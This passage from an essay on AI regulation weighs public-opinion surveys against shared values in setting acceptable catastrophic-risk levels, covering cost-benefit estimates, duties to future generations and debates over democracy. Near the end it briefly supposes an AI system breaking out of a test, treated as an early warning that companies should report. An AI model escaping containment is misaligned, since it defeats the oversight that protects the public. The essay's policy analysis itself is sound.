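The closest evidence to such a test comes from a choice experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to each compare nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

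Participants chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, but those gaps were about a quarter as large. In some 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls the safety and innovation figures toward 50%. Where the aims differed, participants must have picked safety about 60% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming majority. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

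Several results suggest that participants' answers were unreliable. About 39% failed an attention check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Only 23% correctly answered all three factual questions, which asked them to recognise a use of AI, an AI company and a commonly feared consequence of AI. Participants also chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, so position alone produced a gap of nearly 12 points.

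The preference for safety was stable. It was much the same among people who knew more and less about AI, slightly stronger among those who passed the attention check, and didn't change significantly with the order of the topics. The preference for government rules was less stable. It was three to four points stronger on the second and third topics that people saw than on the first. Since the average preference was only about three points, it must have been close to zero on the first topic. People seem to have already had a view on safety and innovation, but to have formed their view on who should write the rules partly while answering.

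Lundgren and Tallberg conclude more confidently that citizens' attitudes to AI regulation are organised and not "diffuse or fragmented". They are right about safety. But they questioned people only once, so they can't say whether the same people would answer the same way next year, and they expect opinions to change as people experience AI.

Other surveys also find public opinion leaning in this direction. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the US. Participants picked three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect, and human rights came first in every country. They wanted governments, not companies, to decide when AI is safe, and rules only for high-risk systems, but many were ambivalent about how to regulate. *Understanding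 support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly reports that many people are both hopeful and fearful about AI, as Zaller's theory would lead us to expect.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important various features were when they chose AI services. Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful output scored 5.65 out of 7 in the US and 5.29 in Germany. Respondents were answering as consumers, in Sagoff's sense, so their scores are weak evidence of what they would vote for. In Germany, people who seldom used AI rated every feature noticeably lower than frequent users did, so opinion there may still have been forming.

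### How much voters care

AI ranks fairly low among American voters' concerns, even after the AI security incidents of summer 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, placing it 11th of 16 issues and far behind the economy at 84%. Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

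A low rank doesn't prove that a preference is weak, because people may care even more about something else. Gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%) ranked barely higher than AI, yet Americans hold strong views on both. Voters also felt strongly about one concrete effect of AI. Some 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and most of that group disliked them a lot. Only 8% liked such leaders.

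The incidents don't seem to have changed opinion much. In January 2026, six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in late September, 64% of adults told pollsters from the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast. The pollsters asked different groups different questions, so the small rise means little. Steady totals also don't show that individuals have steady opinions, since a large crowd answering by coin toss would produce about the same total each time.

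Wording makes a larger difference. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, based on a poll from around the beginning of March, only 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. These answers can be consistent, since someone can think this unlikely and still want the government to prevent it. But a politician could make the public seem nearly united by quoting only the first figure, or evenly split by quoting only the second.

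Voters also agree less as questions get more specific. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast and staying ahead of countries like China. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A regulator can learn from these polls that people want caution, but not how much risk a cautious developer may impose.

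### The argument from weak preferences to values

These findings suggest an argument for value-promoting regulation that even someone who wants to follow public preferences might accept:

1. A government has a duty to follow citizens' preferences only where they have a determinate one.
2. Citizens have no determinate preference about the required level of AI safety.
3. The government must set some level.
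4. It should then base the level on values that citizens can be expected to share.

According to this argument, the public has no preference on this question for a regulator to override, so a regulator who relies on shared values isn't disobeying anyone. This is different from claiming that rights override what people want.

### Does the duty lapse when views are weak?

The usual reasons for following public preferences depend on people having some. Citizens can't set a limit for themselves if they have no opinion on it, and an official can't give equal weight to views that nobody holds. An owner who has never thought about fire rates doesn't know better than anyone else what a lower rate is worth to her.

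Weak preferences are often still definite, so low public interest in AI doesn't free a regulator to do as she likes. If people's preferences are uninformed, she has a reason to inform them before she decides. People with no view on how safe AI should be may still have a view on who should decide. Participants in the AlgoSoc survey, for example, said that governments should decide what is safe.

Citizens can also have preferences about dangers they haven't yet considered. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key described "latent opinion", the opinion that would form if something went wrong, and observed that sensible officials try to anticipate it. Voters may have no view today on how well a company must protect its AI models from theft, but they would quickly form one if a stolen model helped someone start an epidemic. They wouldn't accept their earlier silence as an excuse for weak security.

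So the duty lapses only where people's preferences are unclear. How far the argument applies depends on how much of the AI safety question falls into that category.

### Do citizens have a view on the level?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) presents the best evidence that they do. Noetel and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians and found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

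"As safe as aviation" could set very different limits for AI, depending on whether it refers to the risk per use or the total deaths per year. Noetel gives aviation's risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, with about 150 deaths a year. If people used an AI service a billion times a day at the same risk per use, about 33 people would die every day, or 12,000 a year, which is 80 times the number who die in aviation.

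A limit of 150 expected deaths a year is also ambiguous when the danger is a rare catastrophe. It allows either a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that 1.5 million people will die or a 1 in a million chance that 150 million will. Many people would see these risks as very different. The 94% probably meant that AI should be very safe, with planes as a familiar example, and weren't choosing between these risks.

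The question about delay does contain numbers, but the researchers chose them. To find out whether people care about reaching 0.5% in particular, the researchers would have to ask other groups about a cut to 1% or to 0.05% and see whether support changed. The study of birds in oil ponds suggests that support might hardly change. Majorities for both a ten-year and a 50-year delay could mean that Australians care enormously about the reduction, or that they didn't think much about the length of the delay.

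Half of the respondents didn't refuse the 1% risk, even though nearly everyone had asked for aviation's level of risk, which is far lower however the 1% is interpreted. These answers can be consistent, because a person may expect ordinary products to be as safe as airliners but accept more danger for an enormous benefit. The level of risk she wants then depends on how large the benefit really is, which she has left for others to work out.

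People's estimates of the danger may be no firmer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of an audience at Harvard put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%. AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5%. The audience chose to attend an event about this risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But they also answered a slightly different question and ticked ranges, whereas the researchers wrote numbers, and the paper lists both differences among the likely reasons.

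Still, the Australian answers rule out many levels of risk. Noetel cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, which people who want anything like the safety of aviation would not accept. One survey in one country, described by a researcher who favours stricter rules, isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the preference for safety in the seven-country experiment.

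The claim that citizens have no determinate preference about the level of risk is therefore too strong, since they seem to reject a risk of several per cent. But a regulator can't use the surveys to decide whether to limit the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and a company might need completely different precautions to meet the stricter limit. The argument still applies to choices within that range.

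### Must the government set a level?

A government could instead leave the level to developers, to their insurers, or to courts that award damages after an accident. People would still be exposed to some level of risk, as with the battery, and the argument depends only on that exposure.

The government can regulate without setting a permanent limit. It could require developers to state their own limits and publish evidence that they meet them. Or it could set a limit that expires after two years unless the legislature renews it. An expiring limit works particularly well when preferences are weak, because it forces officials to reconsider it once people have had time to form a view.

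### What should fill the gap

Suppose a regulator accepts everything so far and has to choose a risk limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. She could keep the existing rules, defer to elected officials, estimate what citizens would want on reflection, or rely on shared values.

Keeping the existing rules is the most modest course. According to Noetel, Australia's Productivity Commission argues that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, because privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws already apply, and clumsy new rules could reduce the country's productivity. Legislatures have approved these laws and people have planned around them, which is a good reason to keep them wherever they cover the danger. But a privacy law doesn't limit how likely a model may be to help a terrorist. Nor can an official justify keeping the old rules by saying the public has no view, because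 this is one of the few subjects on which it clearly has one. In the Australian survey, 83% thought that regulation already lagged behind the technology, and when people had to choose which worried them more, 74% chose too little regulation over too much.

Deferring to elected officials has a stronger claim, because voters chose them and can remove them. About four in ten American adults in the September 2026 poll trusted neither party on AI, and 63% of voters in the January one lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it. But a legislature keeps its authority even when voters distrust it. If Congress limited the yearly risk to 1 in 100,000, the regulator should enforce that limit, whatever she thought of its reasons. Deferring to legislators settles whose decision she should accept, but not how they should make it, and they have heard no more from voters about the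 level than she has. If they pass the question on to her with a phrase like "as far as feasible", she still has to choose the level herself.

Estimating considered preferences is the most serious alternative, since it stays closest to what citizens would want. It should work well where people lack only facts. It works less well where their preferences are vague, because someone can know everything about battery fires and still not know whether ten are too many. And if people form their preferences from the material in front of them, an official briefing will help shape those preferences. A briefing could truthfully describe a risk as 1 in 1,000 a year or as about 7% by 2100, and the same people might tolerate the first and reject the second. If groups given different briefings agreed on an acceptable level of risk, their agreement should count for more than any official's reading of shared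 values. If they disagreed, the regulator would learn the range of their views but would still have to choose within it.

The remaining option is to rely on shared values, and Nelson, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, also wants AI policy to build on them. He concedes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but that people disagree vehemently about what is fair in practice. The same is true of safety, which can also conflict with other shared values. Most adults in the September poll thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Regulators can therefore sincerely appeal to shared values whether they loosen a limit to promote prosperity or tighten it to protect lives.

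Values can still narrow the choice. Someone with no opinion on how much risk is acceptable still has an interest in not having strangers risk her life for profit, and in staying alive, if only to enjoy the prosperity or form an opinion later. While views are unformed, these interests favour making developers prove that their models are safe enough and starting with a limit near the strict end of the range, because citizens can later relax a limit they find excessive but can't undo a catastrophe.

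Strict limits can also cause deaths, for example by delaying a medicine. This is a good reason to find out what a limit would delay, and to loosen it where the benefits are large and likely. But setting a limit too strictly and setting it too loosely are not equally serious mistakes, because the public can later relax a strict limit, while the worst catastrophes might leave nobody alive to tighten a loose one.

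Shared values are therefore more useful for choosing a starting point than for justifying a final number. The regulator should turn to them only for what remains open after she has respected the public's clear preferences and any level the legislature has set, and has looked for informed opinion that stays stable under different briefings.

### Who made the views weak?

The argument gives officials and developers a reason to keep public opinion weak. Officials gain discretion whenever citizens have no clear preference. Developers know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, and if they withhold the worst test results, they can later point out that the public doesn't seem worried.

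Officials can also overlook citizens without hiding anything. AlgoSoc counted 62 mentions of innovation in the European Commission's 25-page AI Continent Action Plan of 2025. The plan mentioned citizens six times, always in connection with teaching them to use AI. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission had turned towards lighter regulation partly because of pressure from the US government and a few large technology companies. People who hear about AI mainly as something to learn and use will have few opinions about how safe it should be.

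Campaigners for stricter rules try to shape opinion too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people respond badly to warnings about existential risk because they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It aims to reframe the message to mobilise the public. If a campaign like this succeeds, the next poll will show more concern, and the campaigners can then cite that poll.

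Trying to change people's minds by telling them true things is legitimate, and democracy would be impossible without it. It is an abuse to hide facts or slant questions and then present the result as independent evidence of what people want. Competition between opposing sides limits this abuse somewhat, but not when only one side has the facts. In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that a slanted presentation has less influence when people also hear a strong case from the other side.

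A reasonable rule is that nobody may benefit from ignorance they caused. A developer that hid its test results shouldn't be able to cite public indifference to argue for a loose limit, and a government that kept incidents secret shouldn't be able to claim that citizens have no view of them. Before officials rely on their own reading of shared values because public views are weak, they should have to publish what they know about the danger and show that they asked the public about it in several different ways. If a later survey finds a stable, informed preference for a particular limit, officials can no longer set a different one based on that reading, unless following the public would violate someone's rights.

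## What is owed to future generations

Suppose a government buries dangerous waste in a store that its engineers expect to leak in 200 years and kill 1,000 people. A better lining would prevent the leak and cost $50 million today. When living citizens have weak views, a regulator can inform them and ask again, but she can't ask the people the lining would save, because none of them has been born. They bear the whole risk but can't vote or state a willingness to pay.

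### Three ways to count people who don't exist yet

On one view, future people count only because living people care about them. The regulator should then require the lining if citizens would together pay $60 million to protect strangers two centuries from now, but not if they would pay only $10 million. Someone who wants regulation to follow public preferences will naturally start with this view.

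On another view, future people have claims of their own, such as a claim that nobody poison them to save money. A value-promoting regulator can protect them much as HSE protects the hypothetical child in the house nearest to a nuclear site, since that method works just as well for a child who won't be born for another 170 years.

Others hold that future people's welfare counts as much as ours. On this view, a thousand deaths in 200 years are as bad as a thousand deaths next week, and $50,000 is a very low price for preventing each death.

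Cost-benefit analysis doesn't fully match any of these views, because it counts later deaths but reduces their value by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the EPA uses rates of 2% and 3%, and that the White House office that reviews federal rules tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At $12 million per death, preventing the 1,000 deaths is worth $229 million at 2%, which is well above the cost of the lining. At 3% it is worth $32 million, which is less than the lining costs, and at 7% it is worth about $16,000.

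One reason for discounting is that invested money grows. If the government put $32 million in a fund earning 3% a year, in 200 years the fund would hold $12 billion, the value analysts place on the 1,000 lives. But that helps the victims only if somebody keeps the fund intact for two centuries and then spends it on them. Another reason is that people prefer to have good things sooner. That is a fair reason to spend your own money now, but it doesn't make a stranger's death matter less if it happens later.

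The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the non-identity problem, which challenges the idea that future people have claims. If the government pays for the lining, some workers will move to different towns, meet different partners and have different children. After 200 years, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the lining. A woman poisoned by the leak therefore can't say that the lining would have made her better off, because with it she would never have been born.

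She can still complain that we knowingly poisoned whoever would live there, and I doubt many people would accept her ancestry as an excuse for that.

That reply covers only people who will exist whatever we do about extinction. If a catastrophe kills everyone in 2080, many of its victims will have been born after today, and they have as good a claim to protection as we do. But the generations who would have followed them won't exist at all, and it is hard to see who could hold a claim to be born. Someone who counts those missing generations as a loss has to believe that a world with more good lives in it is better, other things being equal, and many people who care equally about everyone who will ever live don't believe that.

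### What the counting does

The expected number of lives saved is the number of people multiplied by the reduction in their chance of dying. Cutting the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 therefore saves 3,300 expected lives in a country of 330 million, and 80,000 in a world of 8 billion. Neither figure includes people who aren't alive yet. At $12 million per life, the benefit to the country alone is about $40 billion.

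Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The same small cut in risk then saves another 100 million expected lives, worth $1.2 quadrillion, or roughly ten times the world's annual output. A government that accepted this calculation would have to give up almost anything for a tiny reduction in risk.

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, is difficult to use as a guide to public policy. Shulman, a researcher, and Thornley, a philosopher, say that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". It supports doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, but it also supports imposing extreme sacrifices on everyone alive.

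Shulman and Thornley describe what a government that took the argument literally might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world, so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Citizens would also miss out on cures that a less cautious government would have allowed. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democratic government could adopt and keep such a policy, because most citizens would stop supporting it.

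### What living people's interests already justify

They argue that a government doesn't need longtermism to justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Their estimates of the danger come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and from an engineered pandemic at 3%. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

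$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, which they say is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

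Nobody can check these figures against past catastrophes of that size. Other estimates of the nuclear risk vary widely. One puts the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leads to war between the United States and Russia at between 0.02% and 0.5%. Ord multiplied two guesses to get his figure for AI, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

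Next they list measures the US government could take over a decade, and add up the cost:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence programmes, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
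| Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Finally they assume that the government pays everything at the start, gets the whole benefit at the end, and discounts at 7%:

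$$\frac{\$1.27\text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}} \approx \$646\text{ billion}$$

The package passes a cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million per statistical life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

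The assumed 1-in-1,000 cut in risk matters most, and they support it only by calling it a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even at a cut of about 1 in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would justify spending $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost, even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happened.

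AI has no such record, but it accounts for more than half of the 17% risk and only about 3% of the package's cost. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it cuts the decade's risk by as little as 1 in 65,000. The same reasoning applies to safety requirements, which developers and their customers pay for instead of the Treasury. A regulator who cares only about living citizens can therefore justify expensive precautions if she has good evidence that they reduce the risk.

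### Objections to the sum

Critics found several weaknesses in an earlier version that Shulman and Thornley posted online in March 2023. One is that the result depends on the size and wealth of the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so its benefit would be about a 25th as large. Shulman and Thornley reply that their assumptions were very cautious and that countries could share the cost. Only the second reply works for Britain, because even the $8 trillion benefit would shrink to $320 billion, which is less than the package would cost.

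Another problem is that a package can pass when half of it should fail. Suppose the first $200 billion achieves nine tenths of the reduction and the remaining $200 billion achieves one tenth. The first half is worth $581 billion and the second only $65 billion, so the government should stop after the first half. The authors think every measure would probably pass on more realistic assumptions. In this example the second half would pass, since a tenth of $8 trillion is $800 billion, but this relies on their guess that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

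Critics also said that officials distrust such speculative figures. The paper answered that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That isn't quite right, because an unbiased estimate only has to be correct on average. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the package cuts the risk by a full percentage point and a 9 in 10 chance that it does nothing, the average is 0.1 points, which is too high nine times out of ten. Cost-benefit analysis needs only the average, so the calculation still holds, but voters should know that they would probably be paying for nothing, much as most people who insure their houses never have a fire.

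The sharpest disagreement was about the phrase "democratically unacceptable". Critics pointed out that good leaders sometimes act ahead of public opinion, as those who ended slavery did, and that asking a government to care about future generations doesn't undermine democracy. The authors agreed that citizens may argue for any policy they like. They objected only to governments imposing burdens far beyond what people would pay, and accepted that a small, wasteful safety rule isn't undemocratic.

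I think they still confuse whether a policy is impractical with whether it is wrong. A policy that would lose the next election may be impractical, but that alone doesn't make it wrong for an elected government to try it. It would be wrong to continue the policy after voters had rejected it.

Critics added that many longtermists accept limits on what a government may demand of anyone, so their view needn't lead to extremes. The reply was that officials can't use such versions of longtermism to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. That is true, but they can't derive a number from the right to life either, and HSE settled on one through consultation and politics.

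### Paying for people we will never meet

Some precautions do little for people alive today. A well-stocked refuge might let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild, but it would save almost none of today's population. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government can still fund refuges on the basis of citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what they would give to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

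There is some precedent for counting altruism. When the US Department of Justice considered a rule on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would exceed the costs if each person who didn't use a wheelchair would pay even a few pennies for it. A common objection is that if I count my neighbour's gain from a programme, I should also count her share of the bill, and the two may cancel out. That objection fails here because future people get the refuge without paying for it.

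The authors think that this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one would. The best precautions against extinction also protect living people, so governments would already have funded them, and each further precaution achieves less. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape would end in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second would cut it by only 0.25.

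They therefore want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about future generations, and to commit not to push governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens would be willing to pay. Otherwise people may suspect that longtermists would sacrifice the present generation if they had the power, and may shut them out of politics.

It is a sensible bargain for living people, but it makes protecting future people depend on a preference that may barely exist. In one survey the authors cite, 23% of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to think about the long term, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. The authors think people could be persuaded, but we would also expect answers to shift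 like this if people were forming a view as they went. And people who offered about $80 to save birds, whether 2,000 or 200,000, might well offer $5 for a refuge whether it protected a million future people or a trillion.

### What we would want earlier generations to have done

Rawls suggested a test that doesn't depend on how generous living people feel. He asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or religion. According to Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the people choosing also wouldn't know which generation they belonged to. They would have to choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

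Someone who didn't know whether she was living today or beside the waste store in 200 years would surely want the lining, which costs about 15 cents a person in a country of 330 million. But she wouldn't want a generation to give up its pensions and medical care to cut a risk by one in a million, because that generation might be hers. Rawls's test therefore explains why we owe something to future people without implying that we owe them too much. It doesn't settle how much we owe, because Rawls says that each generation must carry its fair share of the burden of preserving a just society, and people will disagree about what is fair.

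According to Porter and Gibbons, the only question of justice between generations that Rawls explored in any detail was how much each should save for later ones, and he never discussed existential risk. They argue that he should have, since no generation would want its predecessors to have endangered its existence. Their argument is somewhat odd, because the people in Rawls's thought experiment belong to a generation that exists, so they know that earlier generations didn't destroy humanity.

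Porter and Gibbons make two arguments about what we owe future generations. The first is that our duties to them come from the nature of fair cooperation over time, and that handing each generation a higher risk than the last violates that fairness. The second starts from Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6. They argue that nobody who might live through that century would want principles that made the danger harder to reduce. The second argument is stronger. We can blame the people who built too many nuclear weapons even though we have survived so far, because we still live with the weapons.

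### The German climate decision

In an order dated 24 March 2021, Germany's highest court applied a similar idea to legislation and held that parts of the country's climate law violated fundamental rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the law set emission limits up to 2030 but contained too little detail about further cuts from 2031.

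Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution can oblige the state to spread the opportunities associated with freedom proportionately across generations. To use invented numbers, suppose Germany can emit another 10 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas before it breaks its climate commitments, and the law allows 9 billion of those by 2030. People who are 15 today will spend most of their adult lives sharing the last billion tonnes. Because driving, heating a home and running a factory all still cause emissions, the government will have to restrict what they do severely. A later government couldn't avoid those restrictions by dropping the target, because the constitution requires the state to protect the climate, partly for the sake of future generations.

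*Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls this a right to "intertemporal freedom" and ranks the decision among the court's most important. According to Clean Energy Wire's *German top court finds key climate legislation insufficient in landmark ruling*, the court said that the law violated the freedoms of the people who had complained, "some of whom are still very young". It did not rule that unborn people have rights. A judge could use this reasoning to protect people from a danger in 2080, because some of today's children will still be alive, but nobody now living could complain about the waste store.

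The court also left most of the decision to politicians. It rejected the rest of the complaints, and according to the Ecologic Institute (2021), it found no breach of the state's duty to protect fundamental rights in the period before 2030. University of Victoria's *German Klimaklage (Neubauer, et al. v. Germany)* notes that legislators had until the end of 2022 to amend the law. They had to specify how the country would share the burden over time, but the court didn't set the schedule itself.

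This is a useful model for other dangers that are hard to reverse. If a government let companies spread a hazardous technology so widely that only drastic controls could later contain it, young people could make much the same complaint. The model fits a small chance of sudden extinction less well, because such a risk doesn't use up a fixed budget year by year.

### Does existential risk count against democracy?

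Porter and Gibbons draw a more radical conclusion from Rawls's test. They argue that people who didn't know their generation would have a reason not to require democracy, by which they mean equal votes and equal access to public office. Such people would want political institutions that reduce existential risk as far as possible. It is doubtful that democracy always does this, and nobody knows which system would, so these people would have a reason to let societies experiment with different political systems.

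Their doubts about democracy rest on three familiar problems. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people don't find it worth their time to learn about complicated policies. For the same reason, they can believe whatever pleases them or their friends with little consequence to themselves. And politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters will see soon, because later generations can't punish them for the harm.

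The alternatives they mention include giving better-informed citizens more influence and choosing legislators by lottery. They don't defend dictatorship, since any experiment would have to respect every other liberty that Rawls's principles guarantee. Nor do they claim that another system would do better, or that their reason outweighs the reasons for democracy, such as Rawls's argument that an equal vote supports people's self-respect.

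Porter and Gibbons answer several objections that could be drawn from Rawls. Rawls described an ideal society whose citizens act justly, but he still assumed that they would be biased and lack knowledge. He meant his principles for reasonably favourable conditions, and he thought the United States met them even under the threat of nuclear war. He wanted everyone to be able to agree on the principles of justice, but in theory everyone could agree to unequal votes. He also worried that people would be unable to accept an inferior position. They reply that a system that kept citizens alive would protect their most basic interests.

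I find that last reply too quick, because the citizens with less influence would have to trust everyone else to protect them.

A more practical objection is that a democracy can keep equal votes while limiting majorities through judicial review or supermajority requirements. Porter and Gibbons say that existing democracies already have many such devices yet do next to nothing about existential risk. They make a similar point about reforms meant to help future generations, such as quotas for young legislators. Voters who thought further ahead could still be badly informed.

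Other defenders of democracy argue that a group can judge well even when its members individually don't. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the majority will be wrong just as often if each person's chance is 49%, and Porter and Gibbons think voters often do worse than chance on complex questions. They accept that today's democracies outperform today's dictatorships, but they suspect that free institutions may deserve more of the credit than elections do, and they note that nobody has tried most of the alternatives.

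Their argument establishes very little, because hardly any institution *always* minimises existential risk. Free speech, for example, sometimes helps people spread dangerous information, and they admit that similar arguments might count against Rawls's other principles. The evidence on AI also doesn't fit their view of voters well. In the surveys discussed earlier, voters worried more about AI than experts did, and large majorities wanted to go slowly. If governments have done too little, voters' ignorance is probably not the main reason.

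Experiments would also be hard to learn from. Porter and Gibbons concede that we can't wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best. We would have to judge each system by how well it dealt with smaller, long-term problems. And if an experiment was going badly, people who had lost their equal vote would struggle to end it.

### The case for keeping liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib defend the institutions that Porter and Gibbons want permission to replace. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even a far future with space colonies and extremely capable AI. They concede that one common argument for democracy, that voters pool their knowledge, may weaken as better technology lets individuals predict things accurately. They put more weight on incentives and on correcting mistakes.

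The argument from incentives concerns how leaders stay in power. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $100,000. A president who needs 5 million voters could give each only $20, so she does better to spend the money on a flood barrier worth $50 to each person. Protection from other catastrophes also benefits everyone. But the unborn cannot vote, and a barrier that does nothing for 100 years wins the president few votes. The argument therefore explains why democracies protect living citizens better than dictatorships do, but not how they would protect future people.

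Goldstein and Salib suggest that people who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to look after the distant future, and that some of what they paid for, such as scientific discoveries, would help everyone born later. They admit that such people might prefer investments whose benefits they could keep to themselves. Those who set safety requirements today cannot count on such long lives to protect future generations.

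Their argument about mistakes is better. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, which they can do without knowing which policy is best. This answers much of what Porter and Gibbons say about ignorance. The argument also gets stronger as the future becomes less predictable and as rulers live longer, since a bad ruler nobody could remove might then stay in power for centuries.

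Goldstein and Salib also question whether people who want to secure the best possible future can do so by liberal means. Some longtermists have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then spend perhaps centuries working out what to aim for. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so Goldstein and Salib suspect that a government would have to block ordinary growth to keep society stable enough for this reflection.

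In another example, a small group with excellent values considers seizing power. It has a 20% chance of success, and success would achieve 50% of the best possible future. Ordinary liberal government would certainly achieve 45%. The coup would achieve only 10% on average, so it is a terrible bet. The numbers are invented, so this doesn't prove that every such coup would be a mistake, but anyone who favours one has to explain why its chance of success would be so much higher than 20%.

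Elections can't correct a mistake that causes extinction, because no voters would be left. Voters therefore have to act on earlier warnings, such as a laboratory leak that kills a few people or an AI system that breaks out of a test. They can do so only if they hear about these incidents, so a government that wants to protect future generations should make companies report them promptly. Unelected guardians could read the same reports, but if they misjudged one, nobody could vote them out before the next warning.

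## Institutions that combine the two approaches

Most democratic governments mix the two approaches, and how they do so determines who makes the final decision. Suppose a city wants a hydrogen depot for its buses. The cheapest design costs £10 million and leaves each of the 100 nearest residents with a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of dying in an explosion. A £14 million design cuts that risk to 1 in 20,000, and a £30million design to 1 in 200,000. The city could combine values and preferences in at least four ways.

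| Combination | What values settle | What preferences settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rights fix a minimum | The highest risk anyone may face | How much further to reduce the risk |
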